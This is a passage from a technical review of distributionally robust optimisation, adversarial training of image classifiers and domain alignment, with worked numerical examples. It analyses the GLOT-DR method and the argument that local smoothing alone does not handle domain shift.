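The second objection is sound. An expected loss over $Q$ averages a number computed for each example separately. The distance between photograph features and sketch features is not such an average, so no choice of per-example loss turns the standard DRO problem into an alignment term. Standard DRO also uses only labelled training data, with no sample from the target domain.

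Perturbed points are guaranteed to stay near their originals only at order infinity, so "purely local" is misleading if it implies that they always do. At finite orders a few points can move far, and because all points share one budget, a long move by one leaves less for the others. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes UDR, a 2022 training method that learns the penalty weight $\gamma$, as drawing on both local and global information. Phan and colleagues solve their problem at order infinity, so all their perturbed points stay in balls of radius $\epsilon$. The global effect of their method comes from a separate term on the unperturbed anchors.

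A large budget does not replace alignment in the earlier example, where clusters of different classes at −1 and +1 moved right by 3 with their labels. An order-1 ball with a budget of 3 contains the shifted distribution, but a budget of 1 is already enough to move both clusters to 0, where no classifier can tell the classes apart. Every classifier therefore has a worst-case error of at least 50% in the larger ball. DRO treats all distributions within the budget as possible and uses no information about which of them the new domain resembles.

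### Gradient penalties and the Lipschitz constant

For a small budget, the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty, and the order of the distance determines the penalty. If the loss is differentiable, a small move $r$ changes it by about $\nabla_x\ell\cdot r$. The largest such change with $\|r\|\le\epsilon$ is $\epsilon\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the Euclidean length for Euclidean moves and the sum of absolute values for moves measured in the maximum norm. Averaging over the data gives, at order infinity and to first order in $\epsilon$,

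$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\epsilon\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|\nabla_x\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\big\|_*.$$

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, obtain this penalty for a variant of the problem with an extra term that discourages the adversary from concentrating a point's mass on a single perturbation. The result holds as the radius and the term's weight both go to zero, with the weight going to zero faster.

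Bai, He and colleagues (2025) show in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that, for Lipschitz losses, the root mean square of the gradient norm replaces its mean at order 2. For two points with slopes of 1 and 3 and a budget of 0.56, the average loss rises by $0.56\times2\approx1.12$ at order infinity and by $0.56\times\sqrt5\approx1.25$ at order 2, because the adversary can then move the steeper point further.

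Order 1 leads to a different kind of penalty. The Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$ is the smallest number such that moving an input by a distance $d$, with its label fixed, never changes the loss by more than $\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)\,d$. If the price in the dual equals this constant, no move pays for itself, and every search stays at its starting point. Hence

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(\hat P,Q)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\epsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell).$$

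The bound holds for any Lipschitz loss and any budget. It becomes an equality if the loss keeps rising at nearly its steepest rate arbitrarily far from some training point, because any penalty per unit of distance below the Lipschitz constant would then make the search value infinite. A convex loss on an unbounded input space can meet this condition. Le and colleagues cite exact results for linear classifiers with the logistic and hinge losses.

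A one-dimensional case shows how much the two penalties can differ. Let all training points lie at 0 and let the loss be $\max(0,x-10)$. The loss is flat at the data, so the gradient penalty is zero, and a radius of 0.1 does no harm. At order 1, an adversary with a budget of 0.1 can move a fraction $0.1/d$ of the mass by a distance $d$. For $d>10$, this raises the expected loss by

$$\frac{0.1}{d}(d-10)=0.1-\frac1d.$$

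As $d$ grows, the rise approaches 0.1, the budget times the Lipschitz constant of 1. If inputs could not exceed 20, the adversary could achieve a rise of at most 0.05, half the Lipschitz bound. Pixel values are also bounded, and the loss of a deep network is usually not convex in its input, so for image classifiers the Lipschitz expression is generally only an upper bound.

The Lipschitz constant is global because it depends on the loss at all possible inputs, including regions without data. An alignment term is global in the sense usual in this field, because it compares whole distributions. Neither a small Lipschitz constant nor close alignment guarantees the other. A function with a slope of 0.01 still gives outputs 3 apart to two domains that lie 300 apart. Conversely, two domains can have the same distribution of features while the loss rises steeply between individual points.

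### Measuring cost in feature space

The reach of a search also depends on how one measures distance. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, adapted the fixed-price method to domain generalisation by measuring the cost between features instead of pixels. Around each training image $x$, their method, ADA, looks for an image $x'$ with a high value of

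$$\ell(f(x'),y)-\gamma\|g(x')-g(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $g(x)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer. It adds the images it finds to the training set with their original labels, trains on the enlarged set, and repeats the search for several rounds.

Measuring the cost in feature space rather than pixel space permits large pixel changes. Suppose a certain colour change moves the features by one tenth of its length. A change of length 5 would then cost 25 in pixel space but only 0.25 in feature space, because it moves the features by 0.5. The hope is that the changed images resemble those from a new domain. Using feature distance assumes that images with similar features belong to the same class, which adversarial examples call into question.

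ADA still involves a good deal of local smoothing. The classifier receives only an image's features, so a pixel change that does not affect them incurs no penalty but also does not raise the loss. During the search, ADA therefore tests the classifier around the features of individual training images. Large pixel changes matter later, because the new images stay in the training set while the feature extractor keeps changing. ADA does not compare the source and target distributions at any step.

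Zhao and colleagues (2020) extended ADA to ME-ADA in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*. ME-ADA adds the entropy of the prediction at $x'$ to the search objective. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. It is 0.325 nats for a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.693 for an even split. The search then favours images the current model is unsure about, as well as those with a high loss.

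### Stronger distributional attacks

Most robustness tests use the same radius for every image, and so measure accuracy at order infinity. Le and colleagues built a two-stage attack for all orders. The first stage collects candidate inputs for each image. From the clean image, it follows the gradient towards each of several other classes in steps of $\epsilon/4$, for up to 16 steps. When the predicted label changes, it repeatedly halves the last step to find a misclassified input close to the boundary. In the second stage, a linear programme sets how much of each image's weight goes to each candidate within the shared budget. Earlier attacks moved all of an image's weight to a single point.

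They tested 18 models. Their widest comparison used six ways of finding candidates on one ResNet-18 network per dataset. The lowest accuracies from any of the six were as follows, with distances in the maximum norm.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Order infinity | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
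| ImageNet, 4/255 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

Much of the fall from left to right follows from the definition, as with the four points, because the ball grows while the budget stays the same. At order 1, an adversary with a budget of 8/255 could even replace 3.1% of the images with any other image, since no two images are more than 1 apart in this norm. Robustness within a fixed radius therefore implies little about robustness to an adversary who can concentrate the budget on easy targets.

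Comparisons within one order are more informative about the attacks. On the CIFAR-10 model at order 2, W-PGD, an earlier distributional attack, reduced accuracy to 46.71%. W-PGD with extra candidates and optimised weights reduced it to 31.42%, and the new search reduced it to 25.19%. These figures are only upper limits on the true worst-case accuracy.

Le and colleagues also prove that the worst-case cross-entropy loss can rank models in the wrong order. With ten classes, a model that gives the true class 0.11 and each other class about 0.099 is correct but has a loss of 2.21. A model that gives the true class 0.49 and another class 0.51 is wrong but has a loss of 0.71. If each model gave these probabilities everywhere in the ball, DRO with cross-entropy would select the model that is always wrong. The problem exists at every order, including ordinary adversarial training. A very low worst-case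 loss is still good evidence of robustness.

### Training against a shared budget

Bai and colleagues object to fixed-penalty training because a chosen penalty may be far from optimal for a given budget. They keep the budget and distribute it using the first-order formula for order 2, which moves each image in proportion to its gradient norm divided by the root mean square of the norms over the whole training set. Each update requires this root mean square, so the method estimates it from a random 10% of the training images and gives each batch its share of the budget. It does not perturb images that the model already misclassifies, which leaves more of the budget for the others. It uses the TRADES training loss, with the order-2 limit in place of a fixed radius.

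They fine-tuned five CIFAR-10 networks that already withstood ordinary attacks, for up to 20 epochs each with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under the order-2 attack rose for all five, by 1.15 to 9.66 percentage points. The original TRADES network went from 42.99% to 50.53%. At order infinity, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points for the two networks that had used only the original training images, and fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three that had used extra data. Clean accuracy fell by 1 to 3.6 points for all five. Training against one shape of ball therefore does not reliably preserve robustness within another.

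Bai and colleagues measured the order-2 gains with W-PGD, and some of the improvement might disappear under a stronger search. A later search by Le and colleagues found far more errors than W-PGD at the same order and budget, though that comparison used a different network.

Liu and colleagues address robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training while the model continues to fit the perturbed training images. They observed it in both UDR and ordinary adversarial training, and attribute it largely to the finite sample. Their adversary can move the inputs and then, within a second budget measured by the KL divergence, shift weight towards examples with a high loss.

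They recorded the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step PGD attack with a radius of 8/255, at the best epoch and after all 200 epochs.

| Training method | Clean | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% |
| UDR | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% |
| Liu and colleagues | 83.34% | 51.95% | 48.58% |

The second budget reduces the late decline of ordinary adversarial training from 7.75 points to 3.36. But its best epoch is worse than that of either alternative, so UDR is better if training can be stopped at the right time. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-100, with a smaller gain at the last epoch.

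### What finite samples guarantee

A worst-case training loss is computed around the sample $\hat P$, while the aim is robustness around the true distribution $P$. Liu and colleagues prove that their training loss is an upper bound on the expected loss under $P$ with probability at least

$$1-e^{-\kappa n}\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the KL budget, $\delta$ is a radius that depends on the Wasserstein budget, and $m$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover the input space. The guarantee holds for all models at once, regardless of how many parameters they have.

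The covering number makes the bound hard to use for images. With Liu and colleagues' settings of $\kappa=0.1$ and a budget of 8/255 at order 1, $\delta$ is about 0.016. For 50,000 training images, the bound is informative only if about 900 balls suffice. They argue that the number stays manageable because natural images vary along few dimensions, and cite an estimate of 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10. But covering even a 26-dimensional cube of side 1 would take about $32^{26} \approx 10^{39}$ such balls. The measured reduction in overfitting supports the method better than this bound does.

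Birrell and Shen bound the difference between the lowest worst-case loss achievable on the sample and the lowest achievable under $P$. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the difference exceeds $2D_n+t$ in a given direction with $n$ examples is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. For 50,000 examples and $t=0.01$, the bound is $e^{-10}$, about 0.00005. $D_n$ measures the complexity of the class of models and goes to zero as $n$ grows under their assumptions, which include a loss that is Lipschitz in the input. For a large network, $D_n$ may be much bigger than 0.01.

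Their result also covers soft limits on the perturbation, where moves within a radius carry no penalty and longer moves carry a growing one. An adversarial example can then go beyond that radius if a particularly harmful input lies just outside it. Earlier guarantees did not cover such penalties, although methods such as UDR use them. In all these results, the sample comes from $P$ and the ball of distributions surrounds $P$. More data improves the estimate of the worst case around the source, but does not bring a distant target domain inside the ball.

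## Joining both kinds in one objective

A learner with unlabelled images from the target domain can train the feature extractor $g$ to give source and target images similar features, in addition to training against the worst distribution near the source. A global penalty that encourages this similarity is called an alignment term. GLOT-DR adds one to adversarial training around each data point. Most alignment terms either compute a transport distance between two batches of features or train a second classifier to tell the domains apart.

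### Aligning batches by optimal transport

Let $x_i$ be a source image with label $y_i$, and $u_j$ a target image without one. Damodaran, Kellenberger and colleagues (2018), in *DeepJDOT*, set the cost of pairing the two at

$$C_{ij}=a\,\|g(x_i)-g(u_j)\|^2+b\,\ell\big(f(u_j),y_i\big),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are weights. The first part is the distance between the features, and the second is the loss on the target image if the source label were correct for it. The alignment term is the lowest average cost over all couplings of a source batch with a target batch.

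Training alternates between updating the coupling and updating the network. An exact solver finds the coupling that minimises the alignment term while the network is fixed. A gradient step then changes the network to reduce that term for the paired images, keeping the coupling fixed. Damodaran and colleagues add the ordinary loss on the source images, because the alignment term trains the classifier only for the target, and source accuracy could otherwise fall.

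The earlier clusters show the effect. Tortoises are at −1 in the source and 2 in the target, and sea turtles are at +1 in the source and 4 in the target. Let the features equal the inputs and both weights be 1. A model trained only on the source data might give "sea turtle" a probability of 0.9 at 2 and 0.99 at 4.

| Pairing | Average squared distance | Average label loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
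| −1 with 2 and +1 with 4 | 9 | 1.16 | 10.16 |
| −1 with 4 and +1 with 2 | 13 | 2.36 | 15.36 |

The lower-cost coupling pairs 2 with the tortoises at −1, and the next gradient step raises the probability of "tortoise" at 2. Local smoothing could not make this correction. But if the labels swapped after the move, the same coupling would pass the wrong label to every target point. *Joint Distribution Optimal Transportation for Domain Adaptation* (2017), which introduced this kind of joint cost, assumes that some map turns the source distribution of images and labels into the target one.

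The 2017 method measured distances between raw inputs and computed one coupling for the whole dataset. Damodaran and colleagues measured distances between features instead, because pixel distances carry little information about what an image shows. They also computed couplings on batches, because the full coupling is too large. For one of their tasks, with 73,212 source images and 60,000 target images, it would have about 4.4 billion entries.

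Small batches create false pairs. Suppose there are 31 equally common classes and each domain supplies 36 images. The source batch then contains no image of a given target image's class with probability $(30/31)^{36}\approx0.31$, in which case the coupling has to pair the target image with another class. Damodaran and colleagues acknowledge that batches can connect images that the full coupling would keep apart, but suggest that this may also act as regularisation.

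### Aligning with a domain classifier

The other main approach comes from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. They train a domain classifier on the features to tell source images from target images. They train the feature extractor to make the domains hard to tell apart while keeping the features useful for predicting labels. A gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass, so ordinary gradient descent can train the whole network.

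The domain classifier's error also gives an estimate of the distance between the domains. If it is wrong on a share $e$ of held-out images, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect separation. Ganin and colleagues justify the method with an earlier theorem for two-class problems. Leaving out terms for the finite sample, it has the form

$$R_T(f)\le R_S(f)+d(S,T)+e^*.$$

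Here $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the error rates on source and target, $d$ is a distance of this kind, and $e^*$ is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single classifier in the chosen class can reach. Alignment reduces $d$ but can raise $e^*$. If the labels swap between domains, and training gives the same features to the points at −1 and 2 and the same features to those at +1 and 4, then every classifier that is right on one domain is wrong on the other. In that case $e^*=1$, and the bound places no limit on the target error. Without target labels, the learner cannot measure $e^*$.

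In a small demonstration, Ganin and colleagues used two interlocking half-moons of 150 points each as the source classes and unlabelled half-moons rotated by 35 degrees as the target. An ordinary network separated the source classes but misclassified some of the rotated points. The domain-adversarial network classified all the source and target points correctly.

A domain classifier's error, like total variation, barely depends on the distance between two separate clusters. Ganin and colleagues note that very dissimilar domains can make the training signal fade early on, and point to a modified loss as a remedy. The transport distance avoids this problem, but its batch estimate depends on which classes the two batches contain.

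### Making the whole batch one point

Standard DRO computes its loss on one example at a time, so the loss cannot include an alignment term. Phan and colleagues solve this by treating each batch as a single point of the distribution.

Take a batch with one source image $x$, its label $y$ and one target image $u$. GLOT-DR repeats each image $n+1$ times to form $Z$, and sets beside it a perturbed copy $\tilde Z$ of the same shape. For $n=2$,

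$$Z=(x,x,x;\;u,u,u),\qquad \tilde Z=(\tilde x_0,\tilde x_1,\tilde x_2;\;\tilde u_0,\tilde u_1,\tilde u_2).$$

The transport cost between them is

$$\rho(Z,\tilde Z)=\infty\cdot\big(\|x-\tilde x_0\|^q+\|u-\tilde u_0\|^q\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{2}\big(\|x-\tilde x_j\|^q+\|u-\tilde u_j\|^q\big),$$

plus an infinite cost for any change of label, where infinity times zero counts as zero. With a finite budget, the adversary cannot move $\tilde x_0$ or $\tilde u_0$, nor can it change a label. This leaves $\tilde Z=(x,\tilde x_1,\tilde x_2;\;u,\tilde u_1,\tilde u_2)$, in which each group contains its clean anchor and two perturbed samples. Birrell and Shen's device of storing an unchanged copy of the input in the label works the same way, but for one example instead of a batch.

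Since $\tilde Z$ contains clean images, perturbed images and both domains, one function can score all of them together. The training problem is

$$\min_f\ \sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde Z\sim Q}\big[L(\tilde Z)+\alpha\,R_{\mathrm{loc}}(\tilde Z)+\beta\,R_{\mathrm{glob}}(\tilde Z)\big],$$

where $Q$ ranges over distributions of $\tilde Z$ within the budget. $L$ is the cross-entropy loss on the source images, clean and perturbed. $R_{\mathrm{loc}}$ adds up the differences $s$ between the prediction at each anchor and at its perturbed samples, with the average of the two KL divergences as $s$. $R_{\mathrm{glob}}$ is the alignment term.

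Phan and colleagues let $q$ go to infinity, so that each sample can move anywhere within $\epsilon$ of its anchor.

### The entropy term and the resulting density

In this form, the worst-case distribution puts all its mass on the most harmful perturbations. Phan and colleagues therefore add $1/\tau$ times the entropy of the coupling between $Z$ and $\tilde Z$, which rewards the adversary for spreading the mass over more perturbations. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* describes an earlier method that learns a distribution of perturbations around each example and also uses an entropy term.

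For a fixed batch, let $F(\tilde Z)$ be the sum in the square brackets above. The adversary then chooses a density $q$ over the permitted perturbations that maximises

$$\int q(\tilde Z)\,F(\tilde Z)\,d\tilde Z-\frac1\tau\int q(\tilde Z)\ln q(\tilde Z)\,d\tilde Z,$$

subject to $q$ integrating to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little mass from one place to another brings no gain, so the derivative with respect to $q$ is the same constant everywhere:

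$$F(\tilde Z)-\frac1\tau\big(\ln q(\tilde Z)+1\big)=c.$$

Solving for $q$ shows that it is proportional to $e^{\tau F(\tilde Z)}$. Since $F$ is a sum, the exponential is a product:

$$e^{\tau F}=e^{\tau\beta R_{\mathrm{glob}}}\cdot e^{\tau\ell(f(x),y)}\cdot\prod_{j=1}^{n}e^{\tau[\alpha s(x,\tilde x_j)+\ell(f(\tilde x_j),y)]}\cdot\prod_{j=1}^{n}e^{\tau\alpha s(u,\tilde u_j)}.$$

The theorem that gives the solution assumes that the global term depends only on the anchors. The first factor is then the same for every permitted $\tilde Z$. It appears both in the density and in the integral that normalises it, and cancels, as does the loss on the clean image. What remains splits into a separate density for each perturbed sample, here for source and target:

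$$q(\tilde x\mid x,y)\propto e^{\tau[\alpha s(x,\tilde x)+\ell(f(\tilde x),y)]},\qquad q(\tilde u\mid u)\propto e^{\tau\alpha s(u,\tilde u)},$$

each restricted to the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around its anchor. These are the sampling densities that Nguyen-Duc and colleagues' local method uses in general form.

Phan and colleagues present this as a closed-form solution that avoids the DRO dual, which they call intractable because it requires minimising over the multiplier that penalises movement. The formula avoids that step mainly because the order is infinity, which leaves no shared movement budget and so no multiplier to find. The integral that normalises each density is still intractable, so the method needs a sampler.

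### Sampling and training

Like Nguyen-Duc and colleagues, Phan and colleagues sample with Stein variational gradient descent, which needs only the gradient of $\ln q$, where the unknown constant disappears. With $n$ samples in one ball, each update is

$$\tilde x_i\leftarrow\Pi\Big(\tilde x_i+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[k(\tilde x_j,\tilde x_i)\,\nabla\ln q(\tilde x_j)+\nabla_{\tilde x_j}k(\tilde x_j,\tilde x_i)\big]\Big),$$

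where $k(v,w)=e^{-\|v-w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$ is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones, and $\Pi$ projects back into the ball. The first part in the brackets moves samples towards higher density, and the second pushes them apart.

The factor $\tau$ sets the balance between the two. For example, suppose two one-dimensional samples lie at 0.10 and 0.12, with $\sigma=0.05$, and the harm $\alpha s+\ell$ has slope 10. With $\tau=1$, the averaged brackets are about 5.9 and 13.3, so both samples move towards greater harm. With $\tau=0.1$, they are about −2.7 and 4.7, so the left sample moves towards less harm.

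Phan and colleagues use $\tau=0.1$, and at that value the exact density is nearly flat in a typical case. Suppose the clean prediction for a tortoise is 0.9 and the most harmful perturbation lowers it to 0.6. The symmetric divergence rises from 0 to 0.269 and the loss by 0.405. With $\alpha=5$, their weight for domain adaptation, the density at the worst point is only

$$e^{0.1(5\times0.269+0.405)}\approx1.19$$

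times the density at the anchor. Exact samples would therefore be little better than random noise.

In short sampling runs with one sample per image, the algorithm is a plain gradient search, as *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2016) notes, and $\tau$ changes only the step length. GLOT-DR then searches for a worst-case point much as TRADES does, but for source images it adds the loss on the true label to the divergence. With several samples, the result also depends on $\tau$, the kernel width, the step size and the number of steps. Phan and colleagues describe the samples as adversarial examples that maximise the harm, a description that fits the search better than the density.

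After sampling, an ordinary gradient step updates the network to reduce the average loss and local penalty on the samples, together with the global term. On PACS, Phan and colleagues drew two samples per image within each batch, with 15 updates and a step size of 0.007. In their tests with a single source domain, they generated perturbed images only two or three times early in training and added them to the training set, as ADA does. These images soon stop being worst cases as the network changes.

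### The global term in each setting

The global term changes with the learning problem.

| Setting | What the global term compares | Cost of a pair | Uses perturbed samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Source batch and target batch | Distance between features and between predictions | No |
| Domain generalisation | Each source domain's images of a class and the pooled images of that class | Distance between features | No |
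| Adversarial robustness | Clean batch and its perturbed copies | Distance between features and between predictions, within a class | Yes |

For domain adaptation, the term is the transport distance between source and target batches. The transport cost between two examples is the squared distance between their features plus half a distance between their predictions. The same term is used for learning from few labels, with labelled images as the source and unlabelled ones as the target. Phan and colleagues credit the term to DeepJDOT and say that their method differs in its local part.

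The two alignment terms differ slightly. DeepJDOT, by Damodaran and colleagues, compares a target prediction with the true source label, while GLOT-DR compares it with the model's prediction on the source image. If a network gives every image the same features and a prediction of 0.5 for each of two classes, GLOT-DR's alignment term is zero, but DeepJDOT's is still $b\ln2$, or about 0.693 times the label weight $b$. In GLOT-DR, only the source classification loss prevents this collapse.

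Domain generalisation provides no target images, but every training image has a label. For each class, the term measures how far each source domain's features lie from the pooled features of all source domains. Suppose photographs of sea turtles have feature 0 and sketches of them have feature 4. The pool has half its mass at each value, so matching either domain to the pool moves half the mass a distance of 4, giving a mean squared distance of 8. If the extractor moves both features to 2, the term is zero. Because the comparison stays within a class, it cannot pair a photograph of a tortoise with a sketch of a sea turtle.

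With a single source domain, the pool is that domain, so the term is zero whatever the features are. Phan and colleagues say in a footnote that the method then reduces to its local part, as in their tests on MNIST and corrupted CIFAR images. Any gain in those tests therefore comes from local regularisation.

In the adversarial setting, the perturbed images serve as the target domain, and the term pulls their features and predictions towards those of clean images with the same label. The printed cost formula does the opposite of what the text describes. It multiplies the cost by 1 for pairs with the same label and by 0 for all others, so pairing a clean tortoise with a perturbed sea turtle has zero cost. If no class makes up more than half of the batch, some coupling uses only zero-cost pairs, and the distance is zero regardless of the network's features and predictions. This is probably a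 misprint for a cost that forbids pairs with different labels.

Even with that correction, the term adds less in this setting than in domain adaptation. One permitted coupling pairs every perturbed image with its own anchor, so with $U_i$ for the features and prediction of anchor $i$, and $\tilde U_{ij}$ for those of its $j$-th perturbed sample,

$$W_d(\text{clean},\text{perturbed})\le\frac{1}{Bn}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{n}d(U_i,\tilde U_{ij}),$$

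where $B$ is the number of clean images. The right-hand side is a local penalty, the average change in features and prediction around each point. If it is small, the global term is small too. The reverse does not hold. Two clean sea turtles with features −1 and +1 could exchange places under perturbation. Each feature changes by 2, yet the two batches have the same features. No such bound exists between source and target domains, because a target image is not a perturbed copy of any source image.

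### What the terms couple

Phan and colleagues claim that their framework can "couple the original and most challenging distributions". It does so for single images, since the local term compares each anchor with its own perturbed samples, as TRADES and virtual adversarial training also do. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), several of whom also worked on Phan's paper, had already brought standard adversarial training methods into Wasserstein DRO in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, using a new cost function and new loss functions.

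The alignment term does not enter the adversary's choice at all. This follows even without the entropy term, because a quantity that depends only on the anchors is a constant for an adversary that cannot move them:

$$\sup_Q\mathbb{E}_Q\big[L+\alpha R_{\mathrm{loc}}+\beta R_{\mathrm{glob}}\big]=\beta R_{\mathrm{glob}}+\sup_Q\mathbb{E}_Q\big[L+\alpha R_{\mathrm{loc}}\big]$$

for a fixed batch of anchors. The objective is therefore an ordinary alignment term plus an ordinary local adversarial objective. One could write down the same sum without treating batches as points or using a Wasserstein ball. The worst-case distribution is the worst only for the loss and the local penalty, and it would be the same if the target domain were aligned perfectly or not at all.

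Bui and colleagues criticise existing adversarial training for perturbing each example independently. The same criticism applies to GLOT-DR at order infinity because, given the network, the density around one image does not depend on any other image, and samples interact only with others in the same ball.

In the adversarial setting, the global term contains perturbed samples, which the theorem's assumption excludes, so the theorem does not cover this case. The factor $e^{\tau\beta R_{\mathrm{glob}}}$ would vary with the perturbations and could not cancel. The correct density would no longer split into separate balls, because the best perturbation of one image would depend on those of the others. Phan and colleagues' sampling procedure has no global term, so training reduces a clean-to-adversarial distance that the search was not designed to increase. The distance may still help as a penalty,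 but the chosen perturbations can understate the worst case of the full objective.

A global term can guide the choice of adversarial perturbations. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019) perturbs a whole batch to maximise the transport distance between its clean and perturbed features, without using labels. Suppose the features are again −1 and +1, each can move by up to 2, and ordinary distance replaces the paper's cosine distance. Moving both right, to 1 and 3, gives a batch distance of 2, but swapping them gives 0. Whether the point at −1 should move to +1 therefore depends on where the other point moves. The alignment term in domain adaptation could guide the perturbations in the same way only if it compared perturbed source images with target images, but GLOT-DR uses clean source images in this comparison.

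Another route lets the adversary change the weight of the examples as well as their position. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) defines the distance from the training distribution $P$ to a distribution $Q$ as

$$\inf_{\eta}\big\{D(\eta\,\|\,P)+C(\eta,Q)\big\},$$

where $D$ is a divergence such as KL and $C$ is a transport cost. The adversary first shifts weight between the examples, which gives the intermediate distribution $\eta$, and then moves them. Birrell and Shen describe the result as adversarial training with reweighting. The weight of an image then depends on the losses of all the others, because the weights have to add up to 1. This couples the examples, but does not compare source with target.

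The two parts of GLOT-DR still affect each other through the network they share. In domain adaptation, Phan and colleagues draw their perturbations in feature space, in balls around $g(x)$ instead of $x$. Training could lower the alignment term without aligning the domains any better, by shrinking all features to a tenth of their size and making the classifier's weights ten times larger. Every prediction would stay the same, but the squared feature distances would fall to a hundredth. The local penalty works against this, because a ball of fixed radius would now reach ten times as far relative to the features. With balls in pixel space, this rescaling would leave the local penalty unchanged. However, the feature-space penalty smooths only the classifier $h$, and does not limit how much a small change in pixels can move the features.

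Since the objective is a sum, one can remove either part without redefining the other. Phan and colleagues call the version without the global term LOT-DR and the version without the local term GOT-DR, and compare both with the full method in domain adaptation. In their semi-supervised runs, LOT-DR took about as long per epoch as virtual adversarial training, and adding the global term increased the time by about 25%. Part of the extra computation comes from a small two-layer network that estimates the transport distance. Damodaran and colleagues use an exact solver instead.

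## The argument that local smoothing misses domain shift

The alignment term in GLOT-DR is worth its extra computation only if local smoothing alone would leave errors on the target domain. Phan and colleagues call global regularisation crucial for many tasks, and the case for that view rests on three premises:

1. A local penalty constrains the model only within the radius $\epsilon$ of the points at which training computes it.
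2. Domain shifts often move data much farther than $\epsilon$.
3. Nothing else in the objective ties the model's output near the source points to its output near the target points.

If all three conditions hold, a model can have a low source loss and a zero local penalty and still misclassify much of the target domain. Local smoothing therefore doesn't guarantee good performance under domain shift, although a smoothed model may still perform well.

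### How well the premises hold

The first premise follows from the definition of the penalty. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also uses the gradient-penalty form of adversarial training, in which each term depends on a single example, so no term compares the model's behaviour at two different examples.

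The second premise is easy to check in pixel space. Brightening an image by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale changes every pixel value by more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, and replacing a white background with a black one changes the background pixels by about 32 times that radius. Xin and colleagues likewise consider small perturbations "less practical" for real-world shifts such as changed backgrounds.

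Robustness to a mild shift may not extend to a slightly stronger one. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think*, trained networks on clean MNIST digits and on digits with noise of standard deviation 0.08, then tested them under stronger noise. With ordinary training, the small networks that did best at a noise level of 0.32 averaged 77.8% accuracy there, 47.7% at 0.40 and 26.5% at 0.48. The best ResNet-50 networks fell from 97.4% to 84.0% and then 54.8%. Choosing networks by their accuracy at 0.32 inflates the accuracy reported at that level, but probably not by the 30 points that the small networks lost between 0.32 and 0.40. These results support the premise only by analogy, because Li and colleagues did not test adversarial smoothing.

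Some shifts change how common certain inputs are without moving any of them. Xin and colleagues distinguish a diversity shift, which brings in new values of a feature such as image style, from a correlation shift, which changes how an existing feature relates to the label. In a correlation shift, for example, sea turtles on beaches might be rare in the source and common in the target. A local penalty averaged over the source data would then cover some beach pictures but give them little weight.

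The third premise is true of the objective but not of the network, because the same weights compute the output everywhere. Smoothing the model near source points therefore also changes its output far away, though the objective does not determine whether that change helps.

### The target-error bound

The theorem that Ganin and colleagues used to justify alignment comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For two classes and any classifier $f$ in a chosen class,

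$$R_T(f)\le R_S(f)+D(S,T)+e^*.$$

As before, $e^*$ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one classifier in the class can reach. $D$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs.

To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the classifier that reaches $e^*$, and let $\delta_S$ and $\delta_T$ be the shares of source and target inputs on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. If $f$ is wrong on a target input, then either $f^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_T(f)\le R_T(f^*)+\delta_T$. By the definition of $D$, $\delta_T\le\delta_S+D$. Wherever the two disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong, so $\delta_S\le R_S(f)+R_S(f^*)$. Adding the three inequalities gives the bound.

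Smoothing around source points can reduce the source error on new examples. But it does not move the domains closer together, and it can reduce $D$ only by ruling out some classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues add that if $e^*$ is large, we cannot hope to find a good target classifier by training on the source alone.

The bound is more useful for separating the causes of target error than for predicting its size. Estimating $D$ from samples adds a term to the bound. With 10,000 unlabelled points per domain, this term is about 0.19 at 95% confidence, even for a classifier with a single adjustable threshold. For a large network, it can be far above 1.

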